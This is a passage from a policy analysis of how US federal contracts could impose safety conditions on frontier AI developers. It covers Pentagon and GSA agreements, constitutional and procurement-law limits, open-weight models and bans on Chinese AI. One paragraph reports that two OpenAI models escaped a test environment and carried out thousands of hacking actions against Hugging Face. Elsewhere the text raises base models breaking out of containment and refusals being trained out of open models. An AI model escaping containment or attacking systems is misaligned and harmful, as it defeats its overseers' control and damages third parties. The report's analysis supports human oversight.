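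OpenAI says it rejected the phrase when the Pentagon proposed it in an earlier draft, and that the final agreement leaves it out. The Pentagon also says the document was a draft. But a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit first confirmed that it was the signed version, withdrew that confirmation hours later, and said days afterwards that it was not final. The lawyer promised to provide the correct document but gave no date.

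A Pentagon spokesperson said that the phrase does not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. That statement is narrower than OpenAI's denial, since a replaced contract would no longer be active. The February 27 version has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government redacted everything under it, so outsiders can't settle the question. OpenAI's account does confirm that the Pentagon asked for such models.

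That request was a big change from the original award. When OpenAI announced its agreement in June 2025, it said all uses had to be consistent with its usage policies.

### The classified-network agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. These networks include one for secret data and others for the most highly classified work. The Pentagon's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies".

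Of the eight firms in the Pentagon's announcement, only OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are frontier developers by the roster used here. Microsoft and Nvidia fall just short. Amazon Web Services and Oracle matter to the Pentagon mainly as cloud companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Microsoft and Amazon Web Services "infrastructure companies" on the day of the announcement, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) noted in a July letter to the defense secretary that Reflection, a startup, had not yet publicly released a model.

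The label matters if people use the announcement to judge how far procurement conditions can reach. A safety clause in Oracle's agreement could require Oracle to secure the computers that run a model, but it would bind the company that trained the model only if Oracle had to pass the clause on. The eight agreements add cloud and chip companies to the Pentagon's AI suppliers, but no frontier developers beyond those that received awards in 2025.

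It is also uncertain whether all eight had signed contracts. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some companies were already under contract while others were still working out the details. The announcements did not give a price or make clear whether the Pentagon was paying every company. Warren complained that the department had given Congress no details of the contracts except that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems, and she asked for the full text by July 20.

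Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google both say their own limits rule out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Critics argue that the contract language behind those promises is not legally binding. OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement contains its restrictions, but The Intercept reads the agreement as ultimately permitting any use the government considers legal.

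Even if these limits are binding, they restrict what the Pentagon may do with a model and don't require OpenAI or Google to protect the model's weights or report an accident.

### Civilian purchasing

Civilian agencies can buy AI through the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of contracts that GSA has already negotiated. Since 2025, GSA has also run OneGov, an initiative through which it negotiates prices with technology companies for the whole government. Before OneGov, each agency negotiated separately.

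The first OneGov deals for AI gave agencies the products almost free. OpenAI and Anthropic charged each agency $1 for a year, as FedScoop reported in September 2025, and Google charged $0.47. xAI charged $0.42 for 18 months, and GSA (2025) said xAI's deal completed the set of frontier models on offer. The low prices got agencies to try the products. By September 2026, more than a million government employees had access to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026).

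In August 2026, FedScoop warned that the OpenAI, Google and Anthropic deals would expire the next month and that GSA had announced no plan to replace them. In the end, none of the three companies dropped out:

- OpenAI signed a new agreement running from October 1, 2026, to the end of 2028. It gives agencies a 50% discount on usage, with no minimum order.
- Anthropic got an extension, and GSA then expanded its agreement on October 27. Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*, reports a 40% discount, also with no minimum purchase.
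- Google's offer expired on November 15, and the company extended it again, as Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*, reports.

GSA's price list now gives end dates of January 2029 for Anthropic, February 2027 for Google and March 2027 for xAI. Anthropic is on the list even though Fortune's *OpenAI in talks with Pentagon after Anthropic blowup* (2026) described the apparent cancellation of all of Anthropic's federal contracts in February.

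The new agreements are closer to ordinary commercial sales because agencies pay for what they use, but the developers still have no guaranteed revenue. GSA's press release says OpenAI's agreement includes the agency's AI terms, which it describes as helping to safeguard government data. GSA announced the agreement about five weeks before its AI clause took effect, and the press release doesn't name the clause, so it is uncertain whether OpenAI must give the seven-day notice of weaker guardrails described in the previous section.

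Many of these sales go through another company. GSA's price list gives a reseller as the contact for each of the four developers, though OpenAI's agreement also allows agencies to buy directly or through a cloud marketplace. When a reseller makes the sale, the government may have a contract with the reseller and only a price agreement with the developer. The reseller would then have to pass any safety clause on to the developer, or GSA would have to write the clause into the price agreement.

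Meta's arrangement is different because agencies had nothing to buy. In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced that agencies could use Llama, a family of models that Meta gives away. GSA verified that Llama met federal requirements, but announced neither a price nor an end date. MeriTalk reported that the free models removed any need for procurement negotiations, so GSA had little opportunity to ask Meta for anything in return. The arrangement also covers only Llama, and Meta's main models are now closed.

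### Counting the contractors

The table covers the five American companies on the roster and the two that narrowly missed it. A direct contractor here is a developer with its own agreement that lets agencies pay for its products.

| Developer | Status in December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Direct contractor | Pentagon prototype and classified-network agreements; GSA agreement to December 2028 |
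| Google | Direct contractor | Pentagon classified-network agreement; GSA offer to February 2027 |
| SpaceXAI | Direct contractor | Pentagon classified-network agreement through SpaceX; GSA offer to March 2027 |
| Anthropic | Direct contractor, civilian only | GSA agreement to January 2029, with sales through resellers |
| Meta | Neither contractor nor known supplier | GSA arrangement for free Llama models |
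| Microsoft (near miss) | Direct contractor | Pentagon classified-network agreement; GSA deal from September 2025 for up to 36 months |
| Nvidia (near miss) | Direct contractor, if it completed its May agreement | Pentagon classified-network agreement |

Four of five is therefore the best single figure for the narrow roster. Counting any formal arrangement with the government would add Meta and make it five of five, but Meta would have few or no obligations to the government.

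A stricter definition would require the developer itself to hold the contract. Anthropic might not meet it, because its 2025 Pentagon agreement appears to have ended and GSA directs its civilian customers to resellers. If the resellers hold those contracts, Anthropic supplies the government through other firms, and the count of direct contractors falls to three of five. Anthropic has done this before, since its Claude model was already running on classified networks as part of Maven, a military software toolkit from the data company Palantir, when the Pentagon announced its eight agreements.

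Only four of the fourteen developers on the broad roster are party to the agreements described here, because none of the nine Chinese developers is. Adding Microsoft and Nvidia would raise the count to six of sixteen, or six of the seven American companies. If the roster were instead the Pentagon's list of eight, every frontier developer would be a military supplier, but only because that list leaves out Anthropic and Meta.

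These figures could change soon. The GSA offers from Google and SpaceXAI are due to expire by March 2027, although both companies would still have their Pentagon agreements. Anthropic's civilian agreement lasts much longer, but if GSA ended it early, the company would have no announced federal agreement left.

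## How much of a contractor's business can a condition legally cover?

The government can require almost any reasonable safety test for a model it buys, but its authority over a developer's other models is much less certain. A developer can therefore hold a federal contract while most of its business stays outside the contract's terms.

The First Amendment restricts the government's power to use its money to control speech outside the activity it is paying for. A condition that comes from a presidential order must also fall within the president's legal authority, which usually rests on the Procurement Act of 1949. That act lets the president set buying policy that promotes economy and efficiency. The leading cases involve family planning clinics, broadcasters and wage rises, so applying them to AI takes some guesswork.

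### Speech outside the contract

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), clinics and doctors challenged the rules for Title X, a federal programme that paid for family planning. Projects that took the money could not counsel patients on abortion as a method of family planning, refer them for it or advocate it. They also had to stay physically and financially separate from any abortion work the same organization did. The Supreme Court upheld the rules because they restricted only the funded project, and the organization running it could still perform abortions and advocate abortion with other money.

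A broader restriction had failed in *FCC v. League of Women Voters of California* (1984). Congress had barred public radio and television stations that took certain federal grants from broadcasting editorials. The Supreme Court struck down the ban, noting that a station that got only 1% of its income from the grants could not editorialize even with private money. The Court added that the ban would have been valid if stations could have editorialized through separately funded affiliates.

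The four developers with 2025 Pentagon awards look more like those stations than like the clinics. The Pentagon initially committed about $2 million to each developer, which is less than 0.5% of annual revenue for any company that meets California's $500 million test.

The government did better in the Supreme Court in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights, Inc.* (*Rumsfeld v. FAIR*, 2006). Some law schools wanted to restrict military recruiters on campus because they objected to the armed forces' policy on gay service members. Under the Solomon Amendment, a whole university loses certain federal funds if any part of it gives military recruiters worse access than other employers. The Court upheld the law without dissent. It reasoned that a funding condition can't be unconstitutional if Congress could impose the same duty directly, and that giving recruiters access is conduct,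 not speech. The schools could still criticize the military and even help organize student protests, as the government's lawyer told the Court.

*FAIR* is the best precedent for a firm-wide safety condition because the Court accepted that an entire university could lose federal funding over the behavior of one law school.

*Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013) is the most difficult Supreme Court precedent for firm-wide conditions. A 2003 law funded groups fighting HIV/AIDS abroad but required almost all of them to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several American groups objected that this would make it harder to work with prostitutes and might force them to censor privately funded discussions. The Court struck down the requirement 6–2. The majority held that the government may use a condition to define the activity it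 is paying for, but not to regulate speech outside that activity. It reasoned that a group can't profess a belief while spending federal money and then take the opposite view on its own time. Speaking through an affiliate would not solve the problem, because the group would have no voice of its own if the affiliate were separate and would look hypocritical if the two were clearly linked.

The majority admitted that this line is "hardly clear", partly because officials can define a programme so broadly that it includes the disputed condition. An agency could claim, for instance, that it was paying for a responsible AI industry and not just a chatbot. The Court has warned that such relabelling will not always work.

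Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the government could choose partners who shared its aims if those aims were relevant to the programme. He also argued that money is fungible, so federal funds free up a group's own money for things the government opposes. A defender of a firm-wide AI condition would make both points, but the majority rejected the first and wanted evidence for the second.

In a 2020 follow-up case, the Court let the government apply the same requirement to American groups' foreign affiliates because those affiliates have no First Amendment rights (SCOTUSblog, *United States Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International*). So a developer's overseas subsidiary might have to accept a speech condition that its American parent could resist.

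All these cases involved funding, and courts may give the government more freedom when it is a customer. But in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from retaliation for their speech. A Kansas county had ended a trash hauler's contract, allegedly because he had criticized its commissioners at meetings and in local newspapers. Judges must weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer, and should defer to the government's reasonable view of those interests. The government also wins if it can show that it would have ended the contract anyway.

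On the same day, in *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, the Supreme Court sided with a towing company that alleged the city had dropped it from a call-out list because its owner refused to donate to the mayor's campaign and backed the mayor's opponent. The Court declined to make a contractor's rights depend on how much it needed government business, which helps AI developers with large private sales.

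These two rulings give more protection to a developer that criticizes a safety clause than to one that refuses to sign it. *Umbehr* left open whether bidders for new contracts can sue. A company that loses an existing contract because its chief executive attacked federal AI policy has a better case. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, covered later, raised a similar issue.

### Economy and efficiency

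The leading case on the Procurement Act is *AFL-CIO v. Kahn*, which the D.C. Circuit decided in 1979. In 1978, President Carter introduced voluntary limits on wage and price increases to slow inflation, and told agencies to require contractors to certify that they were following them. A company that broke the limits could lose a government contract worth more than $5 million and become ineligible for future ones. Labor unions sued.

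The court upheld the programme because it found a "sufficiently close nexus" between the limits and economical, efficient buying. It reasoned that contractors that held down their prices would charge less, and that lower inflation would reduce the government's spending later. The majority stressed that its ruling was not a "blank check" for the president.

*Kahn* helps anyone drafting a firm-wide AI condition, because Carter's limits applied to a contractor's wages and prices generally, not just to its government work. The court also read "economy" and "efficiency" broadly to include quality, suitability and availability as well as price. It cited as precedent decades of presidential orders against discrimination by contractors. Another appeals court had justified one of those orders partly on the ground that suppliers who shut out minority workers raise the government's costs and delay its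 projects.

For a long time the law seemed to favor presidents. The Justice Department once wrote that every court to consider the question had found the president's authority broad. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* says that a requirement may need only an "attenuated link" to economy and efficiency.

The courts became less predictable after President Biden ordered contractors in 2021 to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19. The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits ruled that he had probably exceeded his authority. The Sixth Circuit read the act as letting the president make the government's buying more efficient, but not make contractors' workers healthier. The Fifth Circuit wanted clearer permission from Congress before a president could influence so many private medical decisions. The Ninth Circuit disagreed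 and accepted that fewer sick workers would mean better performance on federal contracts. Biden ended the mandate in May 2023, before the Supreme Court had settled the question, and the Ninth Circuit later vacated its ruling as moot.

Requiring a safety test for an AI model is closer to ordinary purchasing than requiring a vaccine, because the test concerns what the government is buying. The vaccine rulings are a bigger problem for conditions on the rest of the company.

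### The diversity certifications

A similarly sweeping order from President Trump in January 2025 told agencies to add two terms to every contract and grant. The recipient must agree that its compliance with federal anti-discrimination law is material to payment, which makes a False Claims Act suit easier to bring. It must also certify that it runs no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that violate that law. This certification also covers the recipient's privately funded programmes.

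The city of Baltimore and two academic associations sued, and a district court blocked parts of this order and a related one. The Fourth Circuit threw out that injunction in February 2026. Its opinion, attached to the Justice Department's *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), emphasizes that the plaintiffs had challenged the orders as written rather than a particular use of them. They therefore had to show that the terms were unconstitutional in every application or had no plainly legitimate scope. JD Supra's *Fourth Circuit Vacates Preliminary Injunction Against DEI Executive Orders* explains that the certification survived because nobody has a constitutional right to run a DEI programme that breaks anti-discrimination law.

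The Fourth Circuit ruled only on a preliminary injunction while the litigation continued, and a similar case was pending in the Ninth Circuit. The law firm Patterson Belknap notes that people can still challenge the orders as applied to them. An agency that tried to stop a contractor from using its own money to run lawful DEI programmes would invite such a suit. In June 2026, Tillipman described continuing litigation over the certification rules, which by then included a more specific clause for contractors.

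The ruling suggests that a firm-wide certification is easier to defend when it only repeats the law. A federal clause could, for example, require a large developer to certify that it follows its SB 53 risk framework. The clause would add no new duty, but a false certification could lead to a False Claims Act suit.

The Fourth Circuit also rejected a claim that one provision ending "equity-related" grants and contracts was too vague. It held that vague wording matters less when the government is funding something than when it is regulating. That could help an agency that writes "dangerous capabilities" into a clause without defining the term precisely.

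### Three possible conditions

Suppose that an agency is buying a chatbot and, on the president's orders, wants to add one of these conditions to the contract:

| Condition | Risk under the First Amendment | Risk under the Procurement Act |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model being sold for dangerous abilities | Low | Low |
| Publish a safety policy covering all the firm's models | Moderate | Moderate to high |
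| Release no open weights above a set capability level | High | High |

**Testing the model being sold** is the legally safest condition. It concerns the product's quality and suitability, which *Kahn* treats as part of economy and efficiency, and it doesn't restrict what the developer says elsewhere. The best objection is that a model's knowledge of biological weapons has nothing to do with how well it summarizes benefit claims, so the agency is using a purchase to regulate a public danger. A judge who liked the Sixth Circuit's reasoning might have some sympathy for this objection. But the agency will run the model on its own systems and have to answer for how its staff use it, which seems enough reason to ask what the model can do.

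A condition requiring a developer to publish a safety policy is contestable. The government's best argument is that the company would be describing its own practices rather than professing a belief. If California's similar requirement is constitutional, *FAIR* suggests that a federal condition is too. The government could also argue that it needs reliable suppliers, and that a serious accident with any of a developer's models might force the developer to withdraw the model an agency depends on.

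The developer would reply that the agency is making it speak about models the agency never bought. A safety policy also involves opinions. A company that thinks warnings of AI catastrophe are exaggerated would still have to explain how it intended to prevent one, and that requirement resembles the pledge in the 2013 HIV/AIDS case. The agency would have a stronger case if it asked only for facts, such as which tests the company runs and who can access its weights.

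Even a purely factual policy might fail under the Procurement Act. The link between a published policy and a better or cheaper chatbot is indirect, and three appeals courts rejected a vaccine mandate that arguably had a closer connection to contractors' work.

**Withholding open weights** is the condition most likely to fail. Its defenders could say that releasing weights is conduct with physical consequences, like exporting equipment, and that the government shouldn't buy from companies that arm its enemies. They could add that a developer's published models may resemble the one an agency uses, so an adversary could study them to find weaknesses in the agency's model.

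On the other hand, the condition would stop a company from publishing something it made entirely with private money, as the ban on editorials did in *League of Women Voters*. If model weights count as speech, the parallel is close. *FAIR* would save the condition only if Congress could ban the release directly, but doubts about such a ban are one reason people turn to contracts. The government might avoid the constitutional problem by letting a separately funded affiliate publish the weights, but then the condition would achieve almost nothing, because the public could download the same dangerous model from the affiliate.

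A narrower clause could bar the developer only from publishing the weights of the model it sells to the agency. That would be much easier to defend, but the developer could still publish a different model with the same abilities.

### If Congress imposes the condition

If Congress wrote any of these conditions into a statute, the Procurement Act problem would disappear, because the government would no longer need that act as its authority. The speech problem would remain, since the Court struck down the editorial ban and the HIV/AIDS pledge even though both were acts of Congress. The testing condition would be very safe, and the safety policy would have a reasonable chance of surviving if it were limited to facts, but the ban on open weights would still be at serious risk of being struck down.

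A statute would be especially helpful for defense contracts. The Government Contractor's *How Presidential Power Over Procurement Can Be a Vehicle for Social Change* (2022) points out that the law behind much of the Pentagon's buying lacks the Procurement Act's language about an economical and efficient system. The presidential orders it discusses therefore cite only the Procurement Act, even though they also cover defense contracts. Section 1513 of the 2026 defense authorization act avoids this difficulty for AI security because Congress gave the instruction.

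An executive order can raise additional legal questions if it resembles a bill that Congress considered but did not enact. The Congressional Research Service describes this problem with a 2011 draft order that would have made contractors disclose certain political spending. If the Banks–Gillibrand reporting bill failed and a president then imposed its requirements by executive order, that order could face the same objection.

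### Separate government versions

A product-level condition is legally safe because it applies only to the product, but the developer has a lot of control over what that product is.

For example, a developer could turn one large base model into both a commercial chatbot and a version for federal agencies that gets some extra training and runs on its own servers. A contract might require the developer to test whether "the model provided to the government" helps with cyberattacks and to protect its weights from theft. The developer could meet both requirements by testing and protecting only the federal version. The "Mission Models" that the Pentagon wanted from OpenAI would also have been government versions, though their purpose was to refuse less.

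Whether a developer keeps its government and commercial products separate depends partly on cost. A single version was cheaper for vendors under the federal accessibility rule, but an AI developer can make a second version fairly cheaply, because extra training on an existing model costs far less than training a new one. A condition that affected the base model would be harder to confine to government products. If an agency required a developer to leave certain biology papers out of the training data, for instance, the developer would have to leave them out for its commercial products too or pay to train a second base model.

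Most of the serious risks arise outside the federal version. A base model could break out of its test environment during training, before the developer had made anything for the government. The developer's staff might also use a more powerful model that no agency had bought to write code or run experiments. A thief who stole the base model from the developer's own machines would get nearly all the abilities of the federal version.

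An agency could partly address this by extending its security clause to any model the federal version was derived from. Such a clause would probably be easier to defend than a duty to publish a safety policy, even though it covers weights the agency hasn't bought. Guarding a server, like giving recruiters access to a campus, is conduct rather than speech. The clause also relates fairly directly to the purchase, since anyone who stole the base model could study it for weaknesses in the agency's version.

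The clause still wouldn't cover a separate, stronger model that only the developer's staff used. To cover that model, the government would need either a firm-wide condition, which would be legally risky, or a law that applied to developers whether or not they had a contract.

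## Do the conditions reach open-weight models?

A procurement condition can bind a company that publishes open weights, but it can't control what happens to the weights once other people have downloaded them. It is therefore most useful before release, while the developer still controls every copy. Federal policy does little at that stage. GSA's clause covers models that agencies already use, and the White House framework for testing models before release covered only closed models when officials presented it in August 2026.

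### The company and its copies

Several companies that publish model weights also work for the federal government. OpenAI and Google have the agreements described earlier, and both publish smaller open-weight models as well as selling closed ones. Nvidia and Reflection, a startup that set out to build open-weight models, were on the Pentagon's May list of suppliers for classified networks. Among the big American companies that publish weights, only Meta, which publishes Muse Spark Open, has no purchase contract that could include a condition.

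If the Pentagon wrote a testing duty into an agreement with Nvidia, Nvidia would owe that duty like any other contractor. But Nvidia would have little control over copies of the model that people had already downloaded. In 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, pointed out that developers who publish weights can't see what users do with them and can't withdraw access. Users can also remove a model's safeguards with extra training and share the altered version. A closed developer that finds a dangerous flaw can change its model or cut customers off, while an open-weight developer can only post a corrected version and hope people switch.

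Some safety obligations therefore serve no purpose once a model's weights are published. For example, the Banks–Gillibrand bill would require companies to report stolen weights within 72 hours, but anyone can download published weights for free.

### One downloaded model, step by step

Suppose a software company downloads an open-weight model, runs it on its own servers and uses it to summarize case files for an agency. Its contract contains GSA's June 2026 draft clause, which has elaborate rules about suppliers.

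The software company first has to work out who fills each of the draft's four roles. According to Crowell & Moring's summary, a developer designs, trains or makes available the model, an operator hosts it, an integrator adapts it to a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished product. In this case, the company fills the last three roles and the model's publisher is the developer, even if the publisher has had no contact with the agency. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small technology firms, objected that publishing an LLM was enough to meet the draft's definition of a developer.

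The company must then show that the publisher is meeting the developer's duties. Under the draft, it could either pass the duties on by contract or get someone with authority at the publisher to attest that the publisher had met them (Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026).

Neither is realistic. The company got the model by accepting a public licence, and open-source licences typically supply software "as is", with the author taking no responsibility for how others use it. Some open-weight licences have stricter terms that limit commercial use or forbid particular applications, according to Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026). But those terms restrict the person who downloads the model and don't entitle that person to the publisher's test results. Alston & Bird report that speakers at GSA's listening session in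 July made the same objection, that there is no contract in which to include the flow-down.

So the publisher has no duties to the government. The company's duties are less clear, because the draft required it to pass duties on to "any subcontractor or service provider" in one of the four roles. A publisher that has never dealt with the company is arguably neither a subcontractor nor a service provider. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, argued that open weights fall completely outside the subcontractor framework. If so, the company has no duties to pass on. A stricter contracting officer might decide that the company is in breach because the model plainly has a developer and that developer has accepted no duties.

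On either reading, the company has duties under the contract, including due diligence and documentation. The draft also took precedence over the contractor's other commercial terms. That precedence would settle a conflict between the company and the government, but it couldn't impose a duty on a publisher outside the contract.

The Coalition argued that firms in the company's position can't perform many of these duties because they don't control the model. The objection is good when a firm rents a closed model over the internet, because the developer can change it without warning. But a downloaded model stays the same until the company changes it, so several of the duties are easier to perform.

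| Duty in the June draft | Could the software company perform it? |
|---|---|
| Name the models it uses and the companies behind them | Yes |
| Restrict access to government data and log how the system processes it | Mostly, because it runs the servers |
| Report security incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
| Give 30 days' notice before replacing or materially changing the model | Yes, because only the company can change its copy |
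| Report weaker guardrails within seven days | Yes |
| Let the government run automated assessments | Yes, though it may have to build the tools |
| Document the model's decision-making and the testing behind it | Partly: it can describe its own set-up and tests, plus whatever the publisher has released |
| Ensure that nobody built partisan judgments into the model | No. It can test the answers but can't audit the publisher's training decisions |

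The company could also test the model for dangerous abilities, and more thoroughly than a customer who only rents access could. But a small software firm is unlikely to employ anyone who can judge whether an answer would help someone make a pathogen. The government has people who can, and it can download the model and test it without asking the publisher. Neither the company nor the government can reconstruct what the publisher knew before release, such as which dangerous material was in the training data or which tests the model failed.

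### Nvidia and Palantir

Nvidia publishes models for others to run, and Palantir builds software on top of other companies' models. Both objected to the June draft, and each thought it put responsibility on the wrong company.

*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports Nvidia's complaint that the draft put duties on publishers who might never receive any government data. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, called this "the opposite of the safeguarding outcome GSA intends". Nvidia argued that the clause would shut open models out of government contracts because publishers couldn't meet the flow-down duties. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open models, because everyone who runs one needs chips, but the worked case suggests it was right about the flow-down. PSC (2026), an association of federal contractors, also called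 those duties unworkable for open-weight developers.

Palantir said it was "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that a platform provider could meet standards for models it didn't control. According to Washington Technology's *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule* (2026), the company went further than most of the 79 commenters and asked GSA to drop its draft AI clause. It argued that GSA lacked the authority to issue the clause and that the clause conflicted with a law favoring ordinary commercial terms. Palantir also expected its government customers to buy AI through other agencies' contracts if GSA went ahead, which would limit the practical reach of any GSA condition, even a lawful one.

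Nvidia's argument is stronger than Palantir's for downloaded models. Palantir can't know everything about how another company trained a model, and holding Palantir responsible for every strange output would be harsh. But a platform provider chooses which models to offer, and it can test them, restrict how people use them and stop offering them. If GSA had accepted both companies' objections in full, an agency could have used an open model for which no company was responsible.

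Another commenter, the Association for Competitive Technology, wanted GSA to exempt open-weight publishers that don't host a service. That seems sensible, because a publisher that also ran its model for an agency would still be covered. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement suggested that GSA negotiate terms with the frontier companies itself and give contractors a list of accepted suppliers. This might work well for OpenAI or Google, which want federal business, but a publisher with no interest in selling to agencies would have little reason to negotiate.

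The Business Software Alliance wanted the clause to cover only developers, and it predicted that open-source developers would not accept government-specific terms "under any circumstances". If the group got its way and its prediction held, the clause would not cover most downloaded models. As a fallback, the group proposed requiring contractors to disclose which model they use and letting the agency decide whether to accept it.

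The Alliance identified another legal obstacle, which also affects closed models. Once the Pentagon publishes a list of permitted clauses in its own acquisition rules, Section 1824 of the 2026 defense authorization act will stop it from requiring any other clause in subcontracts for commercial products. Because the Pentagon buys heavily through GSA's contracts, a duty passed down to a model's developer could be enforceable when a civilian agency places an order but not when the Pentagon orders the same product under the same contract.

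GSA seems to have accepted Nvidia's main point in its final clause, which has been in force since October. The clause binds contractors and the subcontractors that handle government data, and a company that only posts weights online handles none. In the worked case, the software company would have to report that it had weakened the model's guardrails, and the publisher would probably have no obligations. Agencies can keep using open models, but the clause reaches an open-weight developer only if it sells the model to the government or runs it for the government.

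### The closed-only framework

The June 2026 executive order directed officials to design a voluntary process for reviewing frontier models before release. On August 4, they showed the resulting framework to a group of AI companies at the White House. According to Axios' *Scoop*, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after their release.

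The review is fairly demanding for a voluntary scheme. For up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

The administration decided not to publish the framework, and accounts of the meeting give no official reason for excluding open models. One likely reason is that its AI Action Plan of July 2025 made open models a strategic priority. Officials may also think current open models are not dangerous enough to need a review, since they said the scope could change as the technology advances. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told companies at the same meeting that they were considering adding open-weight models.

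One criticism of the exclusion is that it leaves out the Chinese open-weight releases that worry Washington most (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). But the framework is voluntary, so including those models would not have made their developers submit them.

The other complaint came from companies that work with open weights. Some didn't know whether they could submit a model, and some feared that customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". This could become a problem if agencies score bidders higher for taking part in federal testing, as Tillipman expects. An open-weight developer would then lose points because it wasn't allowed to take part. The simplest fix would be to let these developers volunteer for testing.

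### Should agencies exempt open models?

Nvidia supported its comment with a July letter it had signed with more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI. The letter argues that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", because they can be breached or fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. With an open model, outside researchers can look for such failures.

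In late July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its strongest models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Mitchell reports that Hugging Face traced 17,600 hacking actions over five days to the two models. The incident is good evidence that closed models need outside scrutiny, but it doesn't show that open models need less. If OpenAI had published the weights, anyone could have deliberately used the same models for hacking.

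The economic case for open models seems stronger. Small firms often build specialized models by adapting open ones because they can't afford to train their own from scratch. The Association for Competitive Technology warned that many small developers would stop publishing their models if doing so exposed them to federal duties they couldn't meet, which would leave the government dependent on a few large suppliers. An agency that runs its own copy of a model also avoids being locked in to one company, because it can keep using the model if the developer raises its prices or falls out with the administration.

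The case against an exemption is the risk of severe harm. NTIA's *Public Safety*, also from 2024, warned that open weights could help non-experts develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, including people who could never have built such a model or obtained this help from a closed one. Copies and modified versions could then spread without the developer's knowledge.

Exempting open models because they are weaker is also risky, since the best of them trail the best closed models by only months. If a closed model is dangerous enough to review in January, an open model with similar abilities may well appear by summer, and the August framework would not require its developer to offer anyone access before release.

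Most of the arguments for an exemption concern duties that continue after release or fall on small developers. They are much weaker against a single round of testing before release. People could still inspect the model afterwards and run their own copies, and a high capability threshold would exempt small firms. Testing would delay the developer somewhat, and a bad result might put it under pressure not to release the model, but this seems justified for a model that could do serious damage.

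### Binding the developer before release

An open-weight developer has as much control over its model as a closed developer does until it publishes the weights. Before then, it can test the model, retrain it or postpone the release. The August framework's assurance about open models applies "once they've been released", so officials could probably add a review before publication without breaking it.

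A contract to supply a particular model usually comes too late to require testing before release, because agencies tend to buy models that already exist. The requirement would have to be in a standing agreement that also covers the developer's future models. The Pentagon has some experience with such terms, having asked four developers in its 2025 agreements to forecast the risks of models they had yet to release. An agency could also require the developer to give government testers access to any model above a set capability level for, say, 30 days before publishing its weights.

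The tests would have to be tougher than those for a closed model. The developer of a closed model can reasonably count its refusals as protection, since customers have to get past them. Outsiders can train the refusals out of an open model, so the testers should do that first and then measure what the model can do. They should also assume that the developer will have no chance to correct mistakes after release. If they found the model very good at breaking into a common type of server, the 30 days would at least let the owners of those servers start fixing them.

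The developer could still publish the model after a bad result. A clause that let the agency forbid publication would raise the constitutional problems described in the previous section. Even a testing clause is easier to defend if the agency is buying the model, for example as a hosted service, than if the developer intends only to give it away.

Among American companies, such a clause could bind OpenAI, Google and Microsoft through their existing relationships with the government, and Nvidia and Reflection if they completed their May agreements with the Pentagon. It would matter most at Nvidia, because OpenAI and Google keep their strongest models closed. Meta has no federal sales to lose, so it could publish a far more capable successor to Muse Spark Open without having to submit it to any agency for testing.

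## Do the conditions reach foreign developers?

None of the nine Chinese developers on the roster has a safety duty under a US federal contract. The main US response to Chinese AI has been to keep it out of government, and a company that can't sell to an agency has no contract that could include safety conditions. French and Canadian developers can compete for federal work, but the large federal AI agreements of the past two years have gone to American firms.

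### The rules on foreign AI

The main statutory ban is the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* (text in AGORA). It gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove from its systems AI made by DeepSeek or its Chinese parent, High Flyer. Contractors may not use this AI to perform Pentagon contracts. The defense secretary can grant waivers for research, security testing, military operations and mission-critical work.

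The section also defines a much larger group of "covered" AI companies, which includes any AI company based in China and therefore all nine Chinese developers on the roster. But Congress only told the secretary to consider excluding this group's AI, so a contractor has to avoid models from Moonshot or Alibaba only if the secretary issues guidance against them. Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) describes the ban as if it already covered the whole group. The law firm also expects the Pentagon to make contractors certify compliance, which would expose them to False Claims Act suits. Many contractors may avoid all Chinese models to reduce that risk.

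Civilian agencies have a separate ban, under an order that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) signed in July 2026 and the government published in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and remove its products, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". An agency can ask for an exception if, for example, removal would disrupt a critical mission.

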